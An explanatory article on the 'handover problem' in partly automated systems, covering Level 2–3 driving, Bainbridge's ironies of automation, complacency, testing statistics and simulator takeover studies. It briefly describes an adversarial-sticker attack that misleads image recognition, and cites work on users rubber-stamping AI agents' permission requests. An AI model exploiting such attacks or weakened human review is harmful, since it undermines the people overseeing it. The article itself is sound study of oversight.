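# The handover problem: regulating automation that works most of the time, from driverless cars to finance

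## What the handover problem is

The handover problem arises when an automated system performs a task well nearly all the time but depends on a person to take over when it cannot continue. That person has little to do for long stretches, but when the system fails, they have to understand the situation and act, often within seconds. A handover is any transfer of control from the system to the person, whether planned, requested by the system or forced by a failure.

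Psychologists and engineers first studied the problem in aviation and industrial process control. Research on cars has grown steeply since about 2010. Lawyers, economists and regulators have also applied the idea to automated trading, lending and financial advice.

### One drive

A commuter is in slow, dense traffic on a Californian freeway on a clear morning. Her car has a Level 3 system, which lets her look away from the road but may require her to take over. Mercedes-Benz sold such a system, Drive Pilot, to American drivers from 2023. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that it worked only on particular stretches of highway in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at speeds up to 40 miles per hour. Engineers call the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which they design a system its operational design domain. The commuter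 switches the system on and starts a film while the car, within those limits, steers, brakes, accelerates and responds to traffic.

A driver's automated car creeps along in a queue for forty minutes without incident, as it has every working day since she bought it. In the first week she looked up every few seconds, but now she hardly looks up at all. Researchers call this automation complacency, which means that people check a system less because it has been reliable so far. A camera behind the steering wheel films her face, and software estimates from the pictures whether she is awake and able to take over. Such monitoring can establish that her eyes are open, but it is much harder to establish whether she knows what the motorcycle in the next lane is doing.

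Then the queue reaches a crash. Police have closed two lanes and are waving cars towards the exit, which the system can't handle. A chime sounds and a red light comes on to signal that she must take control. This is called a takeover request, or a "transition demand" in some laws.

Two intervals start with the chime. The time budget runs until the system can no longer handle the situation or harm occurs. The takeover time runs until her first deliberate control input. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) note that researchers usually detect this input when the steering wheel turns by more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than a tenth of its travel. Putting her hands back on the wheel does not count, because drivers seem to do that largely by reflex, at about the same speed whatever is happening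 ahead. Before her first deliberate input, she has to stop watching the film, look up, work out which lanes are open and choose one.

Liang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the average takeover time across studies was 2.72 seconds, while the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A car travelling at 40 miles per hour covers about 49 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 350 metres in 19.79. Within each study, some drivers usually take much longer than the rest, so a time budget that suits the average driver will be too short for many others.

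If she does nothing, the car attempts a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it tries to reach a safe state by itself, typically by switching on the hazard lights and slowing to a controlled stop. It may stop in a live lane, which is better than driving on into the crash scene but much worse than taking the exit.

### Three conditions

The problem on that freeway required three conditions: the system rarely fails, the person has little to do until it does, and the time to recover is short. If any one is missing, the problem changes and usually gets easier.

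Suppose failures were common. Adaptive cruise control is a system that holds a set gap to the car in front. A version that let the gap shrink in every bend would be a poor product, but its driver would soon learn to keep a foot near the brake. She would be tired and annoyed, and seldom surprised. Failures can also become so rare that a human backup is pointless: nobody keeps watch over an automatic gearbox. The difficult systems lie between these two, reliable enough that trusting them on any given day is reasonable, and still certain to need a person eventually. (Why reliability wears down attention is a question for the psychology of monitoring.)

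A driver using only adaptive cruise control still has to steer, which obliges her to look at the road. SAE International is the engineering body behind the standard scale of driving automation. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) states that field evidence on such single-function systems has not revealed significant misuse, and that monitoring the user is mainly worthwhile at the next two levels up, where the car both steers and controls its speed. This expert committee's judgement is given without figures, but it fits the idea that idleness matters as well as trust.

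A handover is less dangerous when there is no time pressure. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless vehicle stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A worker at a remote site looks through the vehicle's cameras, recognises an empty bag and clears the vehicle to proceed. Even if the worker had been idle for an hour and needed a full minute to make sense of the pictures, the passengers would arrive late but nobody would be hurt.

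All three conditions are matters of degree. Liang and colleagues classify a takeover as highly urgent when the driver has eight seconds or less before a collision, and as low in urgency when the driver has 15 or more. But whether a warning is short depends on what the driver is doing. Eight seconds is plenty for someone who glanced at the road a moment ago and may be too little for someone absorbed in a film, so a designer who allows more distraction has to provide more warning.

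### Who watches the road, and who rescues whom

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation everywhere). The handover problem concerns the middle levels, which differ in who watches the road and who must keep the car safe when the system reaches its limits.

| Level | Who watches the road | What the person may do | Who rescues whom |
|---|---|---|---|
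| Level 2 | The driver, throughout | Let the car steer and control its speed, while supervising it | The driver rescues the system, with or without a warning |
| Level 3 | The system | Look away, while staying able to respond | The driver rescues the system after a takeover request |
| Level 4 | The system | Behave as a passenger, within the set conditions | The system brings itself to a safe state |

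A Level 2 driver has to monitor and must not wait for an alert, while a Level 3 driver does not have to monitor but must be receptive to a takeover request. SAE International explains the difference with a fire alarm, which a person can hear and respond to by leaving the building without having monitored it. After making a takeover request, a Level 3 system has to keep driving for at least several seconds.

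Level 4 differs from Level 3 in what the maker can guarantee. Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves, but only when there is a clear hard shoulder. They are still Level 3 because somebody has to be available where there isn't one.

The SAE International levels describe the role that the design expects a person to play, not what the person actually does. Under the scale, a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is running is still the driver. "Level 2" therefore means that someone is supposed to be watching, whether or not anyone is.

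Some writers use the phrase "handover problem" only for Level 3 automation, but that definition assumes the answer to an empirical question, whether drivers stay engaged at Level 2. The claim that they do is now common in the motor trade. FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy*, for example, presents Level 2 as a way round the handover problem because the driver stays engaged at all times. That would be right if drivers did stay engaged, but experts at a roundtable in January 2023 doubted it. They stressed that crashes and near misses are frequent even at Level 2 because drivers react late, according to *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report on the meeting by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body. The experts gave no counts, so it remains unclear how frequent these incidents are.

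The question has become more pressing as the market has changed. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes BMW and Mercedes-Benz retreating from Level 3 because of high cost, weak demand, slow regulation and the system's limited use to most buyers. Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (November 2026) reports that BMW was leaving the feature off its revised 7 Series while continuing to develop it. Other carmakers, in China and North America, still say they intend to offer Level 3. Meanwhile, the German firms are selling "Level 2+", an informal name for advanced systems, often hands-free, that offer more automation on more roads. Drivers must keep watching the road and remain responsible throughout.

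### When no alarm sounds

The commuter's chime signalled a requested handover, in which the system detects that it is near its limits and warns the driver while it can still drive. For example, if a radar sensor fails, a Level 3 system registers the fault, issues a takeover request, slows the car and keeps driving for some seconds while the driver prepares to take over.

A silent failure gives no such signal, because the system detects no fault. The International Transport Forum points out that an automated vehicle can behave dangerously with every part in working order, for example by turning into a bicycle lane. It also describes an experiment in which researchers put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, in a pattern they had computed, and image-recognition software then consistently classified it as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. Such deliberate attacks are rare on ordinary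 roads, but the experiment shows that software can produce a wrong reading in the same way as a right one, without an error that could trigger an alarm.

A Level 2 system may fail without warning, and the driver is expected to catch the failure. SAE International does not count a brief lapse caused by the limits of the system's design as a system failure. The Polish news site Interia reports in *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu* that owners of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the Netherlands must step in when danger arises, even if the car signals no problem.

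At Level 3, the driver should respond to a failure that anyone would feel, such as a burst tyre pulling the car to the left, even if the system issues no takeover request. She isn't expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror. But suppose the software misreads the road while the car still feels normal. If the system issues no request and the driver is watching a film, as the design allows, no one is in a position to catch the error. Level 3 therefore requires a system that can detect in time when it is reaching the limits of what it can handle, which is a separate ability from driving well within them.

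The studies of takeover time that Liang and colleagues reviewed start the clock at the takeover request. A silent failure comes with no request, so strictly there is no time budget. The person has only the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm, and spends part of it discovering that there is something to do. An average of 2.72 seconds from an alarm is a poor guide to how long that discovery takes.

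### A risk that falls between two sets of rules

Most countries examine cars and drivers separately. Vehicle rules cover brakes, tyres, steering and electronics, and either the maker certifies that a model complies or an authority approves it. Licensing rules cover the driver's eyesight and fitness, knowledge of the road rules, and skill at the wheel. The International Transport Forum highlights this split because software now does much of what the driving test used to examine, so a vehicle may be approved without its driving ability being tested as a person's would be.

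Even if a car meets every technical standard and its owner has a clean licence, neither examination has tested whether that owner, forty minutes into a film, can take control of that car in the time it allows. This depends on the owner, the car and how long the owner has used it without incident, so it may well change between the first week and the second year.

Some participants at the forum's roundtable proposed to remove the difficulty by refusing to allow Level 3 at all. Inside the operational design domain either the human would drive or the maker would take full responsibility, and control would pass to the human only when the human wanted it. Their reasoning was that a disengaged driver is unlikely to judge a sudden hard situation better than the machine that has just given up on it, so the takeover request may simply move the risk on to the driver. The International Transport Forum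 calls the idea "somewhat radical" and thinks it deserves serious consideration. It would certainly end the handovers that arrive by chime. It would leave Level 2 in place, though, along with the failures that arrive without one. (The duties that the law now lays on drivers and makers are a separate matter.)

### The same structure on a trading desk

A fund wants to sell two million shares without driving the price down. Its trader gives the order to an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into thousands of small ones and releases them through the day. She sets the limits and then supervises it alongside a dozen other orders. The program has done this for months without trouble.

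At twenty to three, the program's price feed freezes. The real market is falling, but the program keeps selling based on the old price. The screen shows no warning, because a price that stays still for a while is not in itself an error. If the share had instead fallen below one of her limits, the program would have paused and raised an alert, which amounts to a takeover request.

This trader is a human in the loop, a person who must approve or can stop what an automated system does. She can stop the program with a kill switch, a control that immediately halts it or cancels its outstanding orders. She may fail to use the switch out of complacency, because after months of smooth running she has stopped checking the second screen, where another feed shows the true price. She may also look, see the lower price and let the program carry on because it is usually right. This is automation bias,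 which means following a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong.

The comparison with the freeway is inexact in places, and the evidence on markets should show how inexact. But the time pressure is greater, because the program can complete many trades in the few seconds she needs to understand what has happened. Pressing the kill switch will not bring back the shares the program has already sold, and it leaves her with half an order still to sell in a falling market.

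## Why a more reliable machine can make its human backup worse

The commuter and the trader stopped checking because months of checking had found nothing wrong. Engineers naturally respond by trying to build a machine that fails less often. This reduces failures, but it also gives the person even less reason to check and less practice at stepping in. Whether people end up safer depends on which effect is larger. Psychologists had this worry about control-room operators long before cars that could steer themselves went on sale.

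### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied the operators of industrial plants, gave the classic statement of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that a designer who thinks of the operator as unreliable and inefficient will automate as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for any of them. Mostly the operator has to watch that the automatic control is working, and take over or call someone when it isn't.

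Taking over requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. These skills decay without use, so experts who have spent years monitoring may have become beginners again. If so, they will also find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. They also take over only when something has already gone wrong, and the job then requires more skill than usual.

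The operator also needs to understand what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must act at once after hours of monitoring has to decide with very little information, and a driver may have only seconds to do so.

Bainbridge thinks monitoring may be impossible, though it sounds easier than taking over. The company installed the automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check its results. If the computer weighs more variables, more precisely and faster than a person can, the operator can't follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. When one looks wrong, it is unclear whether the operator should override it, since the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good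 enough.

Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. Operators at a plant with frequent alarms get their practice in the course of a normal day. But companies train operators to follow procedures, then rely on them to think when no procedure applies. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the criticism to the discipline of fitting machines to people. They argue that its standard remedies (training, procedures, design and more automation) can add to the problem.

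Bainbridge's paper is five pages long and draws on engineering experience and a modest number of studies. She explains why a human backup might get worse as a machine gets better, but doesn't estimate how much worse.

### Four separate difficulties

Later writers on machine learning have divided the problem Bainbridge described into four: capacity, attention, attitude and the loss of skill. This matters because a remedy for one can leave the others unsolved. A louder alarm helps a driver who is looking away, but not one who has forgotten how a car behaves on ice.

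Capacity is the limit on how much a person can take in, however hard they try. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this limit in the supervision of AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task on their own. These programs produce plans, intermediate results and requests for permission faster than users can properly review them, and users start approving requests without reading them closely. This is a position paper, and it calls some of its evidence early, but the mechanism is the one Bainbridge described. Her answer was to make the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient, though few buyers of fast software are likely to want that.

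People cannot keep watching for something that hardly ever happens. Norman Mackworth, whose 1950 report Bainbridge cites, had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as the session went on. Bainbridge concluded from such "vigilance" studies that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens.

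The half-hour figure can't be treated as a safe limit for drivers, because performance in these tasks declines gradually and a road offers more to look at than a blank dial. But the finding does undermine the hope that conscientious people can stay alert just by deciding to. Bainbridge notes that requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps, but someone has to notice when it is broken. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, report that ship operators who supervise automatic position-keeping described their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic", with many alarms sounding at once when something did happen.

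Automatic control can also hide the faults the operator is watching for. If a valve slowly sticks, the controller may compensate, and the operator sees normal readings until the controller can adjust no further and the process is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" and to report unusual corrections as they make them.

Complacency is a problem of attitude. A complacent watcher has stopped trying to pay attention, unlike one with a vigilance problem, who tries but can't. In a typical experiment, participants fly a simple simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system checks the engine gauges and occasionally misses a fault. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed such work in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the person's attention. People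 attend to the manual tasks and neglect the automated one, which seems to run without them. They tend to catch more of the automation's failures when it is visibly unreliable.

Monitoring a reliable machine less closely is usually a sensible use of limited attention, which may be why the habit is so hard to train away. Both experts and novices have it, and extended practice does not remove it. Parasuraman and Manzey thought that training people in how to divide their attention might help. They also discussed an experiment in which participants who were held accountable for their performance showed less automation bias, but warned that the result was not conclusive. Adding a second person helps less than one might expect, because people tend to put in less effort when they share a monitoring task.

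Skills fade more slowly. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills. The same may happen with driving if some drivers rely on automation from the week they pass their test. One remedy is to have operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Another is simulator training, but it can't include faults that no one has thought of, so training has to cover general strategies as well as responses to particular faults.

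### The arithmetic of missed failures

A simple model captures the trade-off:

harm rate = failure rate × probability that the person misses the failure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a carmaker improves its system twice, and that drivers become less attentive each time.

| System (invented numbers) | One failure every | Failures missed | One crash every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 1,000 km | 1% | 100,000 km |
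| Improved version | 10,000 km | 20% | 50,000 km |
| Mature version | 1,000,000 km | 70% | about 1.4 million km |

The improved version fails a tenth as often as the early one but crashes twice as often, because its drivers miss 20 times as large a share of the failures. The mature version is by far the safest, even though its drivers are the least attentive. A tenfold drop in failures reduces crashes only if the share that drivers miss rises less than tenfold, and the same applies to gains of other sizes.

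Greater reliability can increase crashes only up to a point, because drivers cannot miss more than 100% of failures. If drivers of the improved version already miss 20%, further inattention can at most multiply crashes by five. Any further gain in reliability of more than fivefold must therefore reduce crashes, even if drivers miss every failure. Drivers of the early version miss only 1%, so its maker might need up to a hundredfold gain to be sure of not increasing crashes.

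The model assumes that all crashes are equally bad and that every missed failure ends in one, although luck and other drivers prevent some. It leaves out the harm people do by stepping in when the machine is right. It also multiplies two averages, which understates the danger if the machine tends to fail when the person is least able to help, for instance at night.

It also shows why adding a weak second supervisor helps less than expected. Two people who each miss 20% of failures would together miss only 4% if their lapses were independent. But if each relaxes because the other is there, each misses more failures and their lapses are no longer independent.

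### The valley in the middle

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, encountered this problem in driverless car testing. Companies test unfinished systems on public roads with a safety driver, a trained employee who sits behind the wheel and intervenes when necessary. Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that a company has to account for both the failures it expects and how well a supervisor will handle failures of that kind and frequency. Their measure includes whether the supervisor reacts correctly as well as in time, so it is slightly broader than the missed failures in the table.

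Their model has five regions. In the first, the car tries to leave the road every few seconds, and any sensible supervisor ends the test. In the second, it fails fairly often, so the supervisor expects trouble and stays alert, and the main worries are whether she can respond well and when she will tire. The third region, a "valley of degraded supervision", is the dangerous one, because failures are still common enough to hurt people but too rare to hold anyone's attention. In the fourth, failures are very rare, and the system detects most of them early enough to warn a driver who has stopped paying attention. This is roughly what makers of Level 3 cars are aiming for. In the fifth, people believe the car practically never fails, and the supervisor is there in case they are wrong.

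A test programme normally moves through these regions in order. Managers who see fewer failures each month will be tempted to relax supervision, for example by lengthening shifts or using one safety driver instead of two. Koopman advises tightening supervision as the system moves from the second region to the third, and relaxing it only once the car by itself is nearly as safe as an ordinary human driver.

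Koopman drew two hypothetical curves for this model, one for better supervision and one for worse, and only the curve for worse supervision dips below the safety of a conventional car. The model therefore shows that an improving system might pass through a period of greater danger, but not that every system must. It also shows that nobody can tell from the failure rate alone whether a given system will.

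If rare failures make people inattentive, one possible remedy is to add artificial ones. Airports can project the image of a weapon on to the X-ray of an innocent suitcase. Supporters call these planted errors catch trials and think they are promising but have little evidence behind them. Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because the operator would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. Planting errors in recorded or simulated cases avoids the direct danger of real ones, but it is hard to see how a carmaker could plant one safely on a motorway.

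### Is there a threshold above which it stops mattering?

The paper that separated the four difficulties also argues that the danger from complacency falls practically to zero once a system's reliability approaches a level that is near perfect, or better than human. On this view, people still become complacent about a device such as an automatic gearbox, but their complacency no longer matters.

The arithmetic supports a version of this. Suppose a society would accept one crash every 100,000 km, the rate of the early version in the table. A machine that fails only once in 100,000 km meets that standard even with nobody watching. A more reliable machine doesn't need the human backup to meet it either, so a poor backup cannot push the harm above the accepted rate.

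But a machine can be better than humans and still be far from perfect. In one comparison, software correctly predicted 75% of the United States Supreme Court's rulings, against 60% for a group of legal experts. Deferring to such a program is better than ignoring it, but an attentive expert might catch some of its mistakes, because people and programs often go wrong in different cases. That benefit is lost if the expert becomes complacent. On a motorway, human drivers rarely crash, so a machine has to be nearly perfect to beat them.

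The claim is weakest where a single failure can be catastrophic. A failure that does a thousand times as much damage has to be a thousand times rarer to cause the same average loss, and the average matters less when no later success can make up for the loss. Calvert and colleagues describe a review of 100 shipping accidents which suggested that automated ships would run aground less often, but that groundings and fires would do more damage with nobody on board to deal with them. For processes that fail within seconds, such as some nuclear reactors, Bainbridge argued that a reliable automatic response is needed, whatever it costs, rather than a human backup. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the plant.

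Below the threshold, the same writers see three options for designers, who can combine them. The first is to use an obviously imperfect tool that nobody will trust blindly, provided it adds information the person lacks. The second is to automate only the parts of the task that a machine does almost perfectly and leave the person with real work on the rest. The third is to wait until the whole system is good enough.

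An imperfect tool can be useful, but as its makers improve it, it may become reliable enough that its users stop checking it properly, while still failing too often to go unchecked. The users may go on believing that they are checking it. Dividing the task between person and machine looks more robust, but only if the automated part is safe to neglect, because the research on complacency indicates that a person who is busy with her own part will neglect it.

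New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, the public body that insures everyone in the country against accidental injury, offers a good example of automation that doesn't depend on people staying vigilant. It receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. In 2018 it planned to have software approve the simple ones, such as a claim for a cut that needed stitches, using statistical models based on 12 million past claims. The software could accept a claim or pass it to a member of staff, but it could not refuse one. If it wrongly accepts a claim, the corporation loses some money, but no injured person loses cover because a tired official approved a machine's refusal.

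Waiting also leads to avoidable deaths if the machine would already have been safer than the people it replaced. Someone also has to judge when the machine is ready. In practice this is often the maker or the buyer, and both have reasons to conclude that it is. Officials in Washington, D.C., used one risk-assessment tool for 14 years before a legal challenge to it succeeded. It apparently stayed in use that long because people assumed someone had rigorously validated it.

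### Why testing before sale struggles with rare failures

Even an honest tester faces a statistical obstacle. Suppose that a car has a probability p of causing a death in any given mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below some limit, a tester needs enough miles that a car at that limit would have had only a 5% chance of such a clean record. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small p gives p ≈ 3/n. Zero events in n trials therefore bound the rate at about 3 in n. (The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many tests. It is not the probability that this particular car is safe.)

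*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this to American roads, where about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show that a fully autonomous car is no worse, a company would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is no higher, would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

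At the time, Google had driven its test cars about 1.3 million miles without a death. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only death rates above about 230 per 100 million miles, some 200 times the human rate. Testing is much more informative about more common harms. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same rule, about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher.

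One crash during the test raises the required distance from about three times the target interval between crashes to about 4.7 times. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, give the example of New York's 13,437 yellow taxis, which together drive about 941 million miles a year and had seven critical crashes in 2015, or one every 134 million miles. A driverless fleet of that size would have to drive for about five months without a critical crash to show that it was at least as safe. Koopman (2018) suggests testing for three to ten times the expected interval between serious mishaps. If that interval is 100 million miles, the upper end is a billion miles, or about 25 return trips along every road in the world.

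Reliability becomes harder to prove as the product improves. A car that fails a tenth as often needs ten times as many miles of driving to prove it, so the evidence is weakest for the systems that are supposed to have passed the threshold.

The human backup also complicates the test, because companies almost always do this driving with trained operators at the wheel. A clean record therefore reflects both the car and the operator. The company can only try to reconstruct afterwards what the car would have done without each intervention. If it sells the car as one that needs a driver's supervision, the relevant figure is the harm rate with an ordinary owner at the wheel, perhaps in the second year of ownership. That owner may miss far more failures than a professional on a test shift.

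Once a carmaker has sold a million cars, those cars may cover 275 million miles in a couple of weeks, but by then the public is testing them. The software also changes during that time. MITRE (2021), an American non-profit research organisation, warns that miles driven before an update may no longer be evidence about the updated car.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that all four AI autopilots it tested in simulation had safety failures in cases that were not among the most critical. Each had them in one or two types of scenario, at rates between 1.7% and 7.3%. This casts doubt on the assumption that a car which copes with the most dangerous situations will also cope with easier ones. Testers rely on that assumption when they concentrate on dangerous situations so that they can drive fewer test miles. Such failures are also awkward for a human backup, because they happen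 when she has no particular reason from the road conditions to be on guard.

Another approach is to combine the miles driven with other evidence. *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026) discusses the RAND model alongside "conservative Bayesian inference", in which the assessor starts with what the design and earlier tests justify believing, then updates that belief with the miles driven. The method makes the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with that starting belief. This can reduce the miles needed, but only as far as the earlier evidence justifies, and a carmaker and a regulator may well disagree about how far that is.

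## What driving experiments show about taking back control

The model of missed failures depends on how often an ordinary person fails to step in, which fleet testing can't measure. Researchers have studied this mainly in driving simulators, where they can stage the same emergency for every driver without hurting anyone. In most of these experiments, a participant practises, lets the car drive itself and starts on a distracting task. The system later makes a takeover request because of a hazard ahead, and the researchers record how soon the participant responds and how well they then drive.

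### One experiment, step by step

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports a typical experiment, which tested 57 people aged 18 to 72 in a stationary simulator at Delft University of Technology. After a ten-minute practice drive, each participant worked on an "n-back" task while the simulated car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h. A blue box moved between positions on a screen, and the participant pressed a button whenever its position matched the one n steps earlier. A higher n required the participant to remember more positions.

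Between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation came on, three beeps sounded and the words "Please Take Over!" appeared on the windscreen. A crash blocked the lane seven seconds ahead, or about 194 metres at that speed. The participant had to stop the n-back task, take control, pull out to the left, pass the crash and return to the right-hand lane. Each participant did this nine times, once for each combination of three traffic densities and three versions of the task. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour any one combination.

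The researchers recorded the car's hardest braking, largest steering angle and minimum time to collision (the closest the driver came to hitting something, in seconds). After each takeover, they asked participants how satisfied they were with their performance, how worried they had been about an accident, and how much more or less time they would have liked.

Nobody crashed, but denser traffic made all six measures worse. The harder memory task brought drivers closer to a collision and left them more worried and less satisfied, but it had no clear effect on whether they thought they had enough time. Drivers may therefore be poor judges of whether a warning was long enough.

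The researchers were most interested in what they call the takeover buffer, the time that remains after the driver's first deliberate input:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

With a seven-second time budget, a driver who first steers or brakes after two seconds has a buffer of five seconds to finish the manoeuvre. Drivers with buffers of five or six seconds did best, with almost no difference between the two, so the researchers suggest that this range may be optimal.

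Every driver had a time budget of seven seconds, so the buffer left after taking over depended only on how quickly the driver responded. A six-second buffer, for example, meant a takeover time of one second. Drivers who responded quickly may have been better drivers or met lighter traffic, so the result doesn't test whether a longer warning would help slow drivers, though it is compatible with that idea.

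### What lengthens a takeover

The same team's review, the source of the 2.72-second average, lists 23 factors that affect takeover time. Liang and colleagues divide them into the demands of the situation, such as traffic, weather and alarm design, and the driver's capability, such as age, fatigue and trust in the system.

In one experiment in the review, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds to take back control in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Holding a phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic density. Older drivers in that experiment were no slower. In another, where participants were reading when the request came, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61. The reviewers warn that such experiments differ in so many details that their results are hard to compare, and this is probably why the evidence on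 age is inconsistent.

Takeover time also depends on how much warning drivers get. In one experiment, drivers took an average of 2.07 seconds to take over when they had three seconds to do so, and 3.47 seconds when they had eleven. A carmaker therefore cannot measure a driver's takeover time once and design around it.

*‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) reports that drivers in a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. The upper figure shows how long a driver may take when a request to take over isn't urgent, but the same driver might have been much faster with a crash ahead.

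Takeover times seem to be shorter in real cars. The review cites 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers, which averaged 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the wider literature. Liang and colleagues treat this as a reason for caution about simulators. The drivers might also explain the difference. If they were professional testers already watching the road, as is usual in manufacturers' test fleets, they would probably take over faster than someone absorbed in a film, whatever the vehicle.

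### A fast response can be a bad one

An early and influential experiment showed why warnings should not be ranked by how quickly drivers respond to them. Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Take over!* (2013), put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator on a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. They told the participants that the automated system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it asked for help, then gave them an absorbing task on a screen. After about 14 minutes the car ahead suddenly swerved to reveal a crash in the lane, and the takeover request came at the same moment. Half the participants had five seconds before they would reach the crash and half had seven. Each met only one such emergency, so nobody could learn from a previous one. A second, smaller group drove the same route by hand and received no warning.

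| | Five-second budget | Seven-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration, after automation | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration, driving by hand | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

(Acceleration here includes braking and sideways forces, so a high figure means a violent manoeuvre.)

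Participants given five seconds' warning acted more than a second sooner than those given seven, but generally drove worse. They braked more often, and three of them were so overstretched that they made needless full stops or swerved on to the hard shoulder. Many drivers in both groups changed lane without looking over their shoulder. The middle lane was empty, but if a car had been in the blind spot, even a participant who took over very quickly could have driven into it.

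The seven-second group did not do well either. Their manoeuvres were about three times as violent as those of people who had been driving by hand. Even people driving by hand with only five seconds were smoother, so the two extra seconds did not make up for having been disengaged from driving. The groups were small, with 28 usable participants after automation and 13 in the comparison group. The difference in violence between the five- and seven-second groups could easily be due to chance, but the gap between automated and manual driving was statistically significant at both five and seven seconds.

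Later researchers nevertheless made seven seconds a common standard, and the Delft team used it too. According to the review, the lesson of the 2013 experiment was "at least seven seconds", and drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation at seven. Other experimenters recommend time budgets of five to 15 seconds. The recommendations vary partly with speed, since one team found seven seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80. They also vary because teams defined success differently. One team wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe, tried budgets of up to a minute and settled on ten seconds. Another asked elderly drivers what they preferred and found that they liked 45 seconds better than 15.

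Researchers have no agreed test of a good takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 different indicators in use, and even sensible ones can mislead. For example, a long minimum time to collision shows that the driver stayed well clear of the obstacle, but a driver can achieve this by braking hard, which is unpleasant for the people in the car and may endanger those behind it.

The reviewers propose that outcomes improve and then worsen as the time budget grows, following an upside-down U. Very short budgets produce panic. Longer ones let drivers look around before they act, but with very long ones drivers may take the request for a false alarm or waste time. A good deal of evidence supports the rising half of this curve, but the falling half is less certain, and the reviewers present the whole curve as a hypothesis for others to measure. They also expect safety to stay high after the peak,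 and most of the decline to come from inefficiency and annoyance. If that is right, a maker who is unsure how long drivers need should prefer to warn too early.

### How long the driving takes to settle

Takeover time ends at the first deliberate input, but the driver's control may stay poor for some time after that. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, measured how long. They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds, driving on a motorway at about 70 miles per hour. In one drive the automation switched itself off after every six minutes. In another it switched off when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds or more. Each time, the driver had to steer and control the speed for a minute before the automation came back.

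For about ten seconds after the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections. They then made many, and the car wandered in its lane. Their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds, by which time a car at 70 miles per hour has travelled more than a kilometre. The pattern was similar whether the automation switched off at regular intervals or because drivers had looked away, although they steered more steadily when the intervals were regular and they could predict the change. When it switched off because they had looked away, their gaze kept wandering for up to 40 seconds.

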